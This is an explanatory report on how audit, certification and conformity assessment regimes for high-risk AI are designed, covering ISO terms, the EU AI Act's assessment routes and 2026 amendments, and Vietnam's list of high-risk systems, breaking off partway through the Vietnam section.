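# National audit and certification regimes for high-risk AI: how they are designed and what early experience shows

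## What audit, certification and conformity assessment mean for AI

A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to stricter duties because its failure or misuse could seriously harm health, safety or rights. Typical examples are software that ranks job applicants, grades exams, recognises faces for the police or supports a medical diagnosis. Some governments now require these systems to be assessed before or during use. Depending on the country, the assessment is done by the provider (the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name), a private assessor or the state. The best-known such law is the EU's AI Act, whose high-risk rules begin to apply only in December 2027 and August 2028. Vietnam, South Korea and New York City have designed their laws differently.

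A regulator wants an assessment to provide evidence, from someone with real access to the system, that it meets the legal requirements. It also wants a named signatory who is accountable if the assessment turns out to be false. Deployers, such as employers and hospitals that use AI systems in their own work, can rarely produce such evidence themselves. Outsiders sometimes do so without a legal mandate. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites the news organisation ProPublica, which reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. But outsiders are limited to the data they can get, while a law can oblige a company to give assessors access to its files.

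Regulators seldom examine AI themselves, partly because qualified people are scarce. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), sets rules for the bodies that certify how companies manage AI. Each auditor needs four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least a year with AI systems, 24 hours of audit training and prior auditing experience. One person may well lack some of the skills an audit needs, according to the rules, so certifiers usually assemble a team. A ministry that wanted to examine every hiring tool and diagnostic program would have to recruit many such teams. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) adds that certification gives regulators "political cover", since they can point to accredited third parties, and that companies accept it because one certificate may open several foreign markets. None of this shows that delegation works.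 Private assessors also recruit from the same small pool of people, so delegating to them doesn't end the shortage.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the older practice of checking ordinary goods. The reference text, ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The object can be a product, a process, a person or an organisation, and it can fail the assessment. In AI law the term usually refers more narrowly to the procedure by which a provider or an assessor shows that a system meets its legal requirements.

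An audit is one activity within conformity assessment. The auditor gathers information about the object and judges how far it meets requirements set in advance. An open-ended search for faults in a system is not an audit by that definition, though it may be useful. Writers on AI use the word more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examinations of the technology and "assurance" when the assessor also reviews the process behind it, while other researchers call both kinds of review an audit. In New York City's hiring law, a "bias audit" is a yearly calculation of how a tool treats different sex and race groups. A legal duty to "audit" therefore has little definite meaning until the law, or a standard under it, specifies what the auditor must do.

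Certification is a written statement by a third party that the object meets the requirements. If the provider makes the statement, ISO calls it a declaration. Under these definitions a company cannot certify itself, although people in the AI field do speak of "self-certification". Accreditation is a formal statement about an assessment body, and covers its "competence, impartiality and consistent operation", in the definition that Gaia-X's *Accreditation* reproduces. ISO writes the standards for these activities but, as its *Conformity assessment* states, does not certify anyone.

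The labels first, second and third party describe the assessor's relation to the object:

- A first-party assessment is one by the provider. It remains first-party if the provider hires a consultant and controls the work.
- A second-party assessment is one by somebody with a user's interest in the object, such as a buyer. ISO puts consumer groups here, and also regulators who apply laws for the protection of consumers and the public.
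- A third-party assessment is one by a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

AI researchers often use a simpler distinction between internal and external audits, and Verma and colleagues count governmental organisations among the external auditors. They also report that outsiders have little trust in internal audits, partly because companies seldom disclose the results. External audits have a weakness too, because a certifier can meet ISO's definition of independence (freedom from another's control or authority) on paper while the company it assesses chooses it and pays its fees.

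### The chain of institutions

Several bodies share the work. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, describes how EU law divides it among them. ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) notes that the handbook is not legally binding but is key to interpreting those rules. The guide covers toys, and a baby's rattle shows how the parts of the work fit together.

Lawmakers set a general requirement that a toy must not endanger a child's health or safety. Standard-writers then turn that requirement into something measurable. Under the European toy standard, for example, no part of a toy for children under three may fit inside a small cylinder about as wide as a toddler's throat. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard, and a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

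A national accreditation body examines laboratories and other assessment bodies for competence and impartiality. A member state can then designate an assessment body to work under the toy law, which makes it a notified body. If harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement and the maker has followed them, the maker may test the rattle itself, which is called internal control. Otherwise, a notified body has to examine a specimen. In both cases the maker compiles the technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the toy, so a parent cannot tell from the mark alone whether anyone else tested it.

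The last participant is the market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products already on sale and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. It also works with customs to control goods at the border, as CMS's *2022 Blue Guide* describes. Under internal control, this authority may be the first outsider to examine the rattle, so a law that requires less before sale depends more on inspectors afterwards.

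The chain is only partly in place for AI. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports that the set was still incomplete in January 2026 and points out that certifiers lack objective criteria without standards. Accreditation has moved faster, at least for certificates about organisations. The British certifier BSI holds accreditation for such work from both the British and the Dutch national bodies, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). Developing countries that want to build this infrastructure are held back by scarce finance, too few specialists and fragmented institutions, according to speakers at a session on World Trade Organization (WTO) rules that Business and Maritime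 West Africa covered.

The comparison with toys also has limits. Two competent assessors will agree on whether a part fits in the test cylinder, but they can disagree about how accurate a diagnostic program ought to be. A provider can also change its software every week, while a rattle stays the same after it is sold.

### Certificates for systems and certificates for organisations

Many of the AI certificates now on offer cover how a company runs its AI management system, meaning its policies, objectives and processes for AI, rather than any particular AI system. They attest that the company meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. The standard requires a company to assess its risks, study the impact of systems that could greatly affect people, and keep improving its procedures. Certification is voluntary and usually lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits,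 according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The standard does not define which risks are high or unacceptable, so those definitions have to come from context, contracts or the law.

*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces the international rules on what auditors do. In stage one, auditors read the documents that describe the management system. In stage two, they check whether the system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies. Before the audit, the company may declare source code or raw data too sensitive to show. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit adequately without them, and must not start if it cannot. The checklist also notes that a management system certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit."

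The same rules try to stop companies from presenting the certificate as approval of a product. ISO requires every certificate of this type to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the certifier's mark may not appear on a product or its packaging. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program from a certified company knows that the company has a procedure for assessing risk and that auditors found people following it, but not how many tumours the program misses. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a method for machines such as robotaxis, adds a separate technical diagnosis to the auditor's finding about the organisation, because the standard does not certify the safety or security of any deployed system.

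Between audits, a certified company must tell its certifier about matters that may affect the management system. The examples in NABCB's checklist are changes in ownership, key managers, sites and scope, and major changes to processes. The checklist does not mention new versions of a model, but its examples are only illustrative.

A certificate for a system gives the hospital a more direct answer to its question, because the assessor examines the program itself. Assessors can use a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a long questionnaire on six topics: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Autischer and colleagues applied it to a program that reads emotions from faces, but had time to cover only reliability and fairness, so their favourable result does not cover the other four topics. Every system certificate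 is similarly limited to what the assessor examined. It also holds only for the version and uses tested, so it does not cover a deployer who uses the system on other people or for another purpose. Unless the scheme also examines the organisation, nobody has checked whether the provider would notice a failure after the sale.

Product and management-system certification can work together. ISO allows a product certification scheme to use an existing management-system certificate, so that assessors need not repeat the same checks. The risk is in treating one as a substitute for the other. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* distinguishes management-system standards, which deal with an organisation's practices, from the AI Act, which deals with the development and deployment of individual systems.

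### Seven choices in every regime

Under ISO's definition, a conformity assessment scheme specifies what assessors examine, against which requirements and by what method. A government that makes assessment compulsory has more to decide. It faces seven decisions in all, and leaving one out of the law usually means leaving it to the companies.

1. Which systems does the law cover? It can list uses, such as hiring or exam grading, or describe a level of risk and leave companies to work out whether they reach it. The second approach ages better, but it lets a provider decide that the law does not apply to its own product.
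2. Who assesses? The candidates are the provider, the deployer, a private assessment body and the state. WTO members have discussed first-party assessment as an option for lower-risk products.
3. When? An assessment can come before sale, at fixed intervals, after an incident, or after a substantial modification, a change large enough that the system needs assessing again. EU product guidance treats a modified product as new if, among other conditions, its original performance, purpose or type has changed, as Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) explains. Assessment after deployment has the advantage of real data, but Verma and colleagues warn that harm can spread before anyone puts the fault right.
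4. Against what criteria? The assessor may have to work from the general words of the law, from a technical standard, from a single prescribed number or from a catalogue of the assessor's own choosing. General words leave more to judgement. A prescribed number is easy to check and may miss most of what matters.
5. Who checks the assessor? An accreditation body, a ministry that grants licences, a professional association or nobody. Rules on conflicts of interest belong here too: under ISO's rules a certifier may not advise a client on AI management and then certify the client's system for it.
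6. What do the assessor and the company publish? In ordinary management-system certification the answer is very little. The certifier confirms on request who holds a certificate, under which standard, for what scope and whether it is still valid, and NABCB's checklist makes nearly everything else confidential. A law can demand more, up to the full report.
7. What follows from failure? A voluntary certifier can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate, and the company may go on selling. Only the state can keep the system off the market, order its withdrawal or impose a fine.

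The choices depend on one another. When providers assess themselves, publishing the results lets competitors, journalists and courts scrutinise careless work. If the file is confidential, only the inspectorate can check it. Strict accreditation of assessors achieves little if the criteria are so vague that a competent assessor could pass almost any system.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how such regimes perform. Legal texts establish what a government requires and of whom, but not whether anyone complies. Theoretical work on testing can set limits on what even an honest, well-equipped assessor could find. Experiments and past cases from other industries show how auditors behave when the client pays, though applying those results to AI takes further argument. Trial assessments show that people can follow a procedure and what kinds of fault it finds. However, their subjects tend to be willing,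 and in the trial by Autischer and colleagues the assessors had themselves rebuilt the system they were judging. Results that companies publish under a mandatory law come closest to ordinary practice, but they leave out companies that ignored the law. Administrative records, such as counts of accredited bodies and inspectors, measure capacity. For the newest certificates these records cover little time, since accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024–2025, according to *LAAF* (2026). Learning whether assessment reduces harm would require comparing what happens to people under assessed and unassessed systems, and most of these sources were not designed for that.

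## How the EU AI Act has high-risk systems assessed

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026, before its rules for high-risk systems began to apply. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, is popularly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks each change in the text of the original act.

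The Act's assessment procedures are detailed, but no provider has yet had to complete them, so there are no results. The procedures become compulsory on 2 December 2027 for one class of high-risk system and on 2 August 2028 for the other.

### Products and uses

The Act has two lists of high-risk systems, and the list a system is on largely decides who assesses it.

Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays usually qualifies, because EU medical-device law requires most diagnostic software to be assessed by a third party called a notified body.

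Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Most of these systems are listed because they influence who gets a job, a loan, a university place or asylum, and they cannot physically injure anyone.

Article 6(3) lets the provider of an Annex III system conclude that the system isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics. Software that converts CVs to a common layout could therefore qualify, but not software that scores the applicants. Providers don't need permission to claim the exemption, but they must document their reasoning and register the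 system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment removed two items from the database entry, including a short summary of the provider's grounds. The entry will still show which exemption the provider relied on, and an authority can ask for the full reasoning.

### What the provider has to show

Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training and test data of suitable quality, build in automatic logs, give deployers usable instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act applies the same accuracy requirement to a CV-screening tool and a tumour detector without giving a figure, so each provider has to argue that its own figure is good enough for the purpose.

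Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, which consists of written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, with named people responsible for them.

The main evidence is the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV prescribes. It describes the system's purpose, version and architecture, and explains where the training data came from and how the provider selected and labelled it. It also contains the provider's risk analysis, its human oversight arrangements, signed and dated test reports, and the accuracy it measured for the groups of people the system will be used on. The provider must list the standards it followed and any changes it plans to make, and keep the file for ten years. Small companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps",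 companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

Article 43 decides who checks all this.

| System | Who assesses it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | Provider's declaration, with no certificate |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Declaration, plus a certificate if a notified body took part |
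| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body, or a public authority if the customer is the police, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution | Declaration and a certificate for up to four years |
| Annex I products | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | Declaration and, if a notified body took part, a certificate for up to five years |

### A CV-screening tool, which its provider assesses

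A program that ranks job applicants falls under the employment category in Annex III. Article 43(2) therefore requires the company selling it to assess it through internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body".

Annex VI describes internal control in three steps. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the program meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. Finally, it verifies that its development of the program and its plans for monitoring it after sale match the documentation. Annex VI doesn't require the people who check the program to be different from those who built it, and it prescribes no particular test. A careful provider will have its tool rank thousands of past applications and compare the results by sex or age, but a careless one could do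 much less and still believe, or say, that it had completed all three steps.

If the provider is satisfied that the program complies with the Act, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for that compliance. It registers itself and the program in the public EU database and attaches the CE marking, which can be digital for software. The provider may then sell the program throughout the EU.

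The database entry contains the declaration, a description of the purpose and basic logic of the tool, and the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, so an outsider can learn something about how well it works. The test reports and the rest of the file stay with the company unless a market surveillance authority asks for them. Under the amended Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider if necessary.

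A false or careless declaration is illegal. Breaches of a provider's main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies. These fines give providers a reason to be careful if they think someone might check.

### A face-recognition system, where the route depends on standards

The same company makes software that searches camera footage for people on a watch list. This is remote biometric identification, which the Act defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. An airport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches their own passport performs biometric verification, which Annex III excludes.

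Under Article 43(1), providers of biometric systems can choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules the Commission can adopt where standards are missing. Providers must use a notified body if neither exists or if they have followed the standards only in part. The same applies to any part of a standard that the EU has cited with a restriction.

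Normally the provider can choose any notified body designated for this type of system. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For these uses, member states must choose as their market surveillance authority either their data protection authority or another authority that meets similar conditions of independence.

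Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body with its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system, and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The notified body examines the quality management system and gives a reasoned decision on it. It also examines the technical documentation for the software, with full access to the training and test data where needed. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it can demand more, and if it is still dissatisfied, it must run adequate tests itself. It can get access to the model and its parameters only after every other reasonable way of checking has failed.

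A notified body that finds the system compliant issues a certificate. If it refuses, it must explain why, and Article 45 requires it to inform other notified bodies, which makes it harder for the provider to find a more lenient one. A provider whose training data did not meet the requirements must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system and may retest the AI system during these audits.

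As with the CV tool, the provider finishes by signing the declaration, registering the software and attaching the CE marking. Here the notified body's identification number follows the marking, so a buyer can tell whether a notified body was involved. The public learns less if the customer is a police force, because systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section of the database.

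### One finished standard out of a planned set

As things stood in late 2026, the provider of the watch-list software would have no choice of assessment route in December 2027.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. Its request, *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes*, covers the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15, the quality management system and conformity assessment. The two organisations missed their first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

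In October 2026, all but one of the standards were still under development. The exception was EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, records that the EU cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. The table combines this information with the list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal.

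| Subject | Article of the Act | European standard | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | 17 | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data quality | 10 | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
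| Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | Draft |

EN 18286 covers how a company handles changes to its systems, suppliers, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission requested a new standard because it wanted one focused on compliance with the AI Act. If a provider follows EN 18286, its procedures are presumed to satisfy Article 17. That presumption doesn't cover the accuracy of its face recognition or the quality of its data, so following the standard isn't enough to let it use internal control for biometrics.

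The CV tool's provider will do its own assessment with or without standards, but the missing standards make that job harder and the result less predictable. Without a standard on bias, for example, the company has to decide for itself which groups to compare and how large a difference to tolerate.

CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft approved in the public enquiry can skip the final formal vote. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. The organisations call this an "exceptional and temporary measure". It may save months, but known objections to a standard could remain unanswered while providers are already relying on it.

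Who writes the standards is also controversial, because a committee's choices can determine what a legal word such as "appropriate" means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 27 November 2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the work more open.

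### Products that already need a safety assessment

Under Article 43(3), Annex I products go through the assessment procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added, so a manufacturer of medical software does not need two separate assessments of one program. When a notified body for medical devices examines a tumour detector, it checks the training data, logs and human oversight as part of the same assessment. Like an Annex VII assessor, it can see data, demand tests and, as a last resort, inspect the model itself. The 2026 amendment also requires the assessor to approve the provider's AI quality management system and audit it periodically.

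This arrangement depends on assessors who know both medicine and machine learning. Notified bodies under the product laws may assess AI if the authority that notified them has checked certain points of independence and competence. The amendment now also requires them to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for these products begin. It sets no deadline for the authority's decision.

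A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application and undergo one assessment, if the product law provides for such a procedure. Bodies already designated under a product law can also use this procedure. A body that works under several product laws has to apply only once and can reuse its existing documents and certificates.

Each body is designated to assess only certain types of system, so one designated for rule-based expert systems won't automatically be allowed to assess a chatbot for patients. A new Annex XIV gives these types codes, first by product law or biometric use and then by technology. The technology codes distinguish systems that process images, text, audio or structured data, and there are separate codes for generative AI and for "emerging" technologies, including AI agents.

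The amendment limits when the use of AI can oblige a manufacturer to seek outside assessment. A toy maker that may assess its own products because it follows harmonised standards keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. But under a later sentence of the amended paragraph, a manufacturer whose product law doesn't require third-party assessment doesn't need it merely because a safety component is a high-risk AI system. These two sentences are hard to reconcile while the AI standards are missing. The wording doesn't settle the matter, but a plausible reading is that the condition about standards applies where the product law itself makes self-assessment depend on standards, and that the new sentence applies to other manufacturers.

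Fewer products will fall into this class. An AI function that serves only convenience, performance or quality control is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Products that need third-party assessment solely because of their radio signals are also excluded. Machinery, such as industrial robots, moves to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. It may also waive individual AI Act requirements for other products whose own laws protect people at least as well, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

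### After the CE marking

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, and the provider can have it extended only after a reassessment. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault in time. The provider can appeal the decision.

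The CV tool has no certificate that could expire, so its provider could assess it once and sell it for ten years without repeating the procedure, as long as the provider made no substantial modification. The provider would still have to keep the tool compliant throughout that time.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale or first use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. A new language model inside the CV tool would be a substantial modification if it changed how the tool treated older applicants and the provider had not planned for it. Selling the tool for choosing which employees to dismiss would also be a substantial modification, even if its code stayed the same.

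If a system continues to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes from a new assessment when the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. This avoids frequent reassessment, but leaves open whether anyone can predict those changes well enough for the original assessment to remain meaningful. It also gives providers an incentive to describe future changes broadly.

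A provider with a certificate must tell its notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a full new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a change requires a new assessment.

A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as an employer that alters a CV tool, takes over the provider's legal duties, including a new conformity assessment. The amended Article 25 requires the original company to help by handing over documentation, explaining known limitations and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the company clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

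Every provider of a high-risk system has to run a post-market monitoring system, actively collecting and analysing data on how its AI system performs and checking whether it still complies. Part of the information has to come from deployers, although the police may withhold sensitive operational data. For a hiring tool, the most useful information often doesn't exist, because nobody learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

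The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The amendment replaces that template with guidance, including a template, due on 2 September 2027. Providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use the guidance before the rules for those systems apply.

Providers must also report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the CV tool could therefore be reportable, if the provider or the employer noticed it.

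### New dates, and a role for the AI Office

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay tied to the availability of standards and guidelines. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* describes the rules as applying six months after the Commission confirmed that these were available for Annex III, and twelve months after for Annex I. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Companies can plan for these dates, but the rules will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

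The delay also enlarges the group of systems that may never need an assessment. Under Article 111, a system already on the market when its rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the Act's preamble, this means essentially the same as a substantial modification. A CV tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain in use indefinitely without a conformity assessment, while an identical tool launched a month later would need one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

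National authorities usually carry out market surveillance, but the amendment gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, sole authority over two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the company that developed the model, with exceptions that include Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The second is AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For example, a national authority supervises a CV tool that a start-up builds on another company's language model, but the AI Office supervises one that the model's developer sells itself. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose fines.

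The AI Office is also responsible for assessing these systems before sale if Article 43 requires a third-party assessment. In practice, this applies mainly to biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition product from a company that also developed the underlying model. The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and lose the assignment at once if they do it badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly. Under the ordinary Annex VII procedure, the provider also chooses the notified body.

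### The dispute over internal control

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, no outsider has to examine a system before it reaches the market. A company that sells lie-detection software for asylum interviews assesses its own product, while a lift with an AI safety component may need assessment by a notified body. People have disagreed about whether this is reasonable since the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

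According to the Act's preamble, it is appropriate to limit third-party assessment of Annex III systems "at least in an initial phase" because Europe's professional certifiers have experience in product safety, and these systems pose risks of a different nature. An inspector who can test a lift cable, for example, has no special competence to judge whether a program treats asylum seekers fairly. If the law required outside approval for every Annex III system at once, providers might have to wait for inexperienced assessors, which would delay useful products, and the certificates might mean little.

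The missing standards support this argument because, as Autischer and colleagues pointed out, certifiers lack objective criteria without them. A notified body that examined the CV tool today would have to interpret the same general words as the provider, with less knowledge of how the tool works. Supporters can add that self-assessment is normal in EU product law and suits software that changes often. It also leaves no doubt about who is responsible, they can argue, because the provider can't blame a certifier for approving its product.

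Opponents reply that the risks are too serious to let sellers assess their own systems. In *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which represent Europe's privacy regulators, asked for third-party assessment before sale as the general rule for high-risk AI. They argued that outside assessment was needed because nobody yet fully understood the risks, whereas the preamble gives that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

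A second objection is that the provider itself decides whether an exemption takes its system out of the high-risk class, whether the system meets the requirements, and whether a later change calls for a new assessment. It can save money by deciding each question in its own favour. Even an honest provider may misjudge its own system, because the people who assess it probably share its builders' assumptions.

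The comparison with ordinary products is also limited, because faults in AI systems can be harder to detect. Parents notice when a rattle breaks, but a rejected job applicant sees only one decision and cannot compare it with thousands of others. Complaints are therefore an unreliable way to find such faults, and a market surveillance authority that waits for them may never investigate. Internal control can still work if authorities inspect files and test systems on their own initiative, which depends on their staff and budgets.

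The exception for biometrics may not last either. Once the EU has cited a full set of harmonised standards, the provider of the watch-list software can choose internal control too, even if it sells to the police. The work of standards committees would then end compulsory outside assessment for some types of AI without a vote in Parliament.

The lack of assessors is a good reason not to have required third-party assessment everywhere from the start, but a much weaker reason to keep internal control permanently, since companies rarely train assessors for a service that no law requires. Biometrics is the only Annex III use with a code in Annex XIV, so a notified body can't be designated to assess hiring or credit tools even if it wants to build up the expertise.

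Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to the other seven areas without a new act of Parliament, though Parliament or the Council can object. The Commission has to consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will need evidence about the quality of self-assessments to do that, but providers don't have to send in their files unless an authority asks.

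## The laws of Vietnam and South Korea

South Korea's general AI law took effect on 22 January 2026 and Vietnam's on 1 March, well before the EU's high-risk rules. Vietnam adopted the EU's requirement that high-risk systems pass a conformity assessment before use, but applies it only to a short list of systems. South Korea requires companies to manage risks and keep records, but makes outside assessment optional. There is little evidence yet of either law's results, because Vietnam's first deadline for listed systems falls in March 2027 and South Korea has suspended fines for at least a year.

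### Vietnam's list of 46 systems

Vietnam's rules are in three texts. The National Assembly passed the law, which sets the main duties, in December 2025. LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) gives it in English. The government adopted Decree 142, which adds the procedures, on 30 April 2026, and it entered into force the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence including business registration requirements* (2026). The prime minister's Decision 33, which names the high-risk systems, took effect on 15 August. For the five and a half months before that, the law had a high-risk class but no official list of the systems in it.

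Vietnam's law defines three levels of risk. A high-risk system can cause significant damage to life, health, legitimate rights, or public or national interests. A medium-risk system can confuse or manipulate people because they don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Many chatbots could fit that description. Everything else is low-risk. The law does not cover AI used exclusively for defence, security or cryptography.

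The definition alone would leave each provider to judge whether the possible damage was "significant", but the list removes most of that judgement. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) interprets the rules as applying high-risk duties only to systems on the list. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) likewise reported that the decree ties high-risk status to the prime minister's list.

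LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the full list in English. It has 46 entries: 31 in transport, seven in ethnic affairs and religion, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in court proceedings. Most of the transport entries concern aviation, including programs that allocate boarding gates or decide how much fuel an aircraft takes on.

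The entries on Vietnam's list are much narrower than the EU's categories. Employment is not on the list, so a CV-screening tool, which is high-risk in the EU, is not high-risk in Vietnam. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays is not high-risk either, because both healthcare entries concern robots and systems that assist or carry out treatment. A lending program is on the list only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves the loan, and the amount reaches a threshold set by the central bank.

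That condition about human approval recurs throughout the list. An airport system that picks out passengers for suspicious behaviour is high-risk only if it triggers an alert or intervention without security staff confirming it first. The same applies to software that recognises faces at a railway station and whose results lead directly to enforcement. In the EU, by contrast, a credit-scoring program remains high-risk even if a bank employee makes every final decision.

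Vietnam's approach concentrates duties on systems whose errors can take effect without human review. It also gives companies an easy way to avoid those duties, because the list does not specify how closely a person must review a system's recommendations. A bank could leave the high-risk class by having a credit officer approve each recommendation, even if the officer approves several hundred a day and almost never rejects one.

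Elsewhere, the Vietnamese list covers practices that the EU prohibits. One education entry covers systems that use biometric data, including data on emotions, to monitor learners. The EU bans AI that infers emotions in schools from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Another entry covers systems that infer a person's ethnicity, belief or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures. The EU bans AI that infers race or religion from biometric data. Vietnam's law has its own prohibitions, mostly on deception, exploitation of vulnerable people and dangerous fake content, but a listed system may be used if it passes its assessment.

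### Classification and the state portal

The provider classifies its own system before putting it into use. Decree 142 makes the provider legally responsible for the accuracy and truthfulness of the classification, according to Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* in the newspaper Lao Động. According to Index.vn, only systems need a classification, and a model counts only as a component of a particular system.

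The provider of a medium-risk or high-risk system must prepare a file that supports the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through a state portal before the system is used. A provider that cannot determine the risk level can ask the ministry for guidance. Deployers may rely on the provider's classification, but if they alter the system in a way that creates new or higher risks, they must work with the provider to reclassify it.

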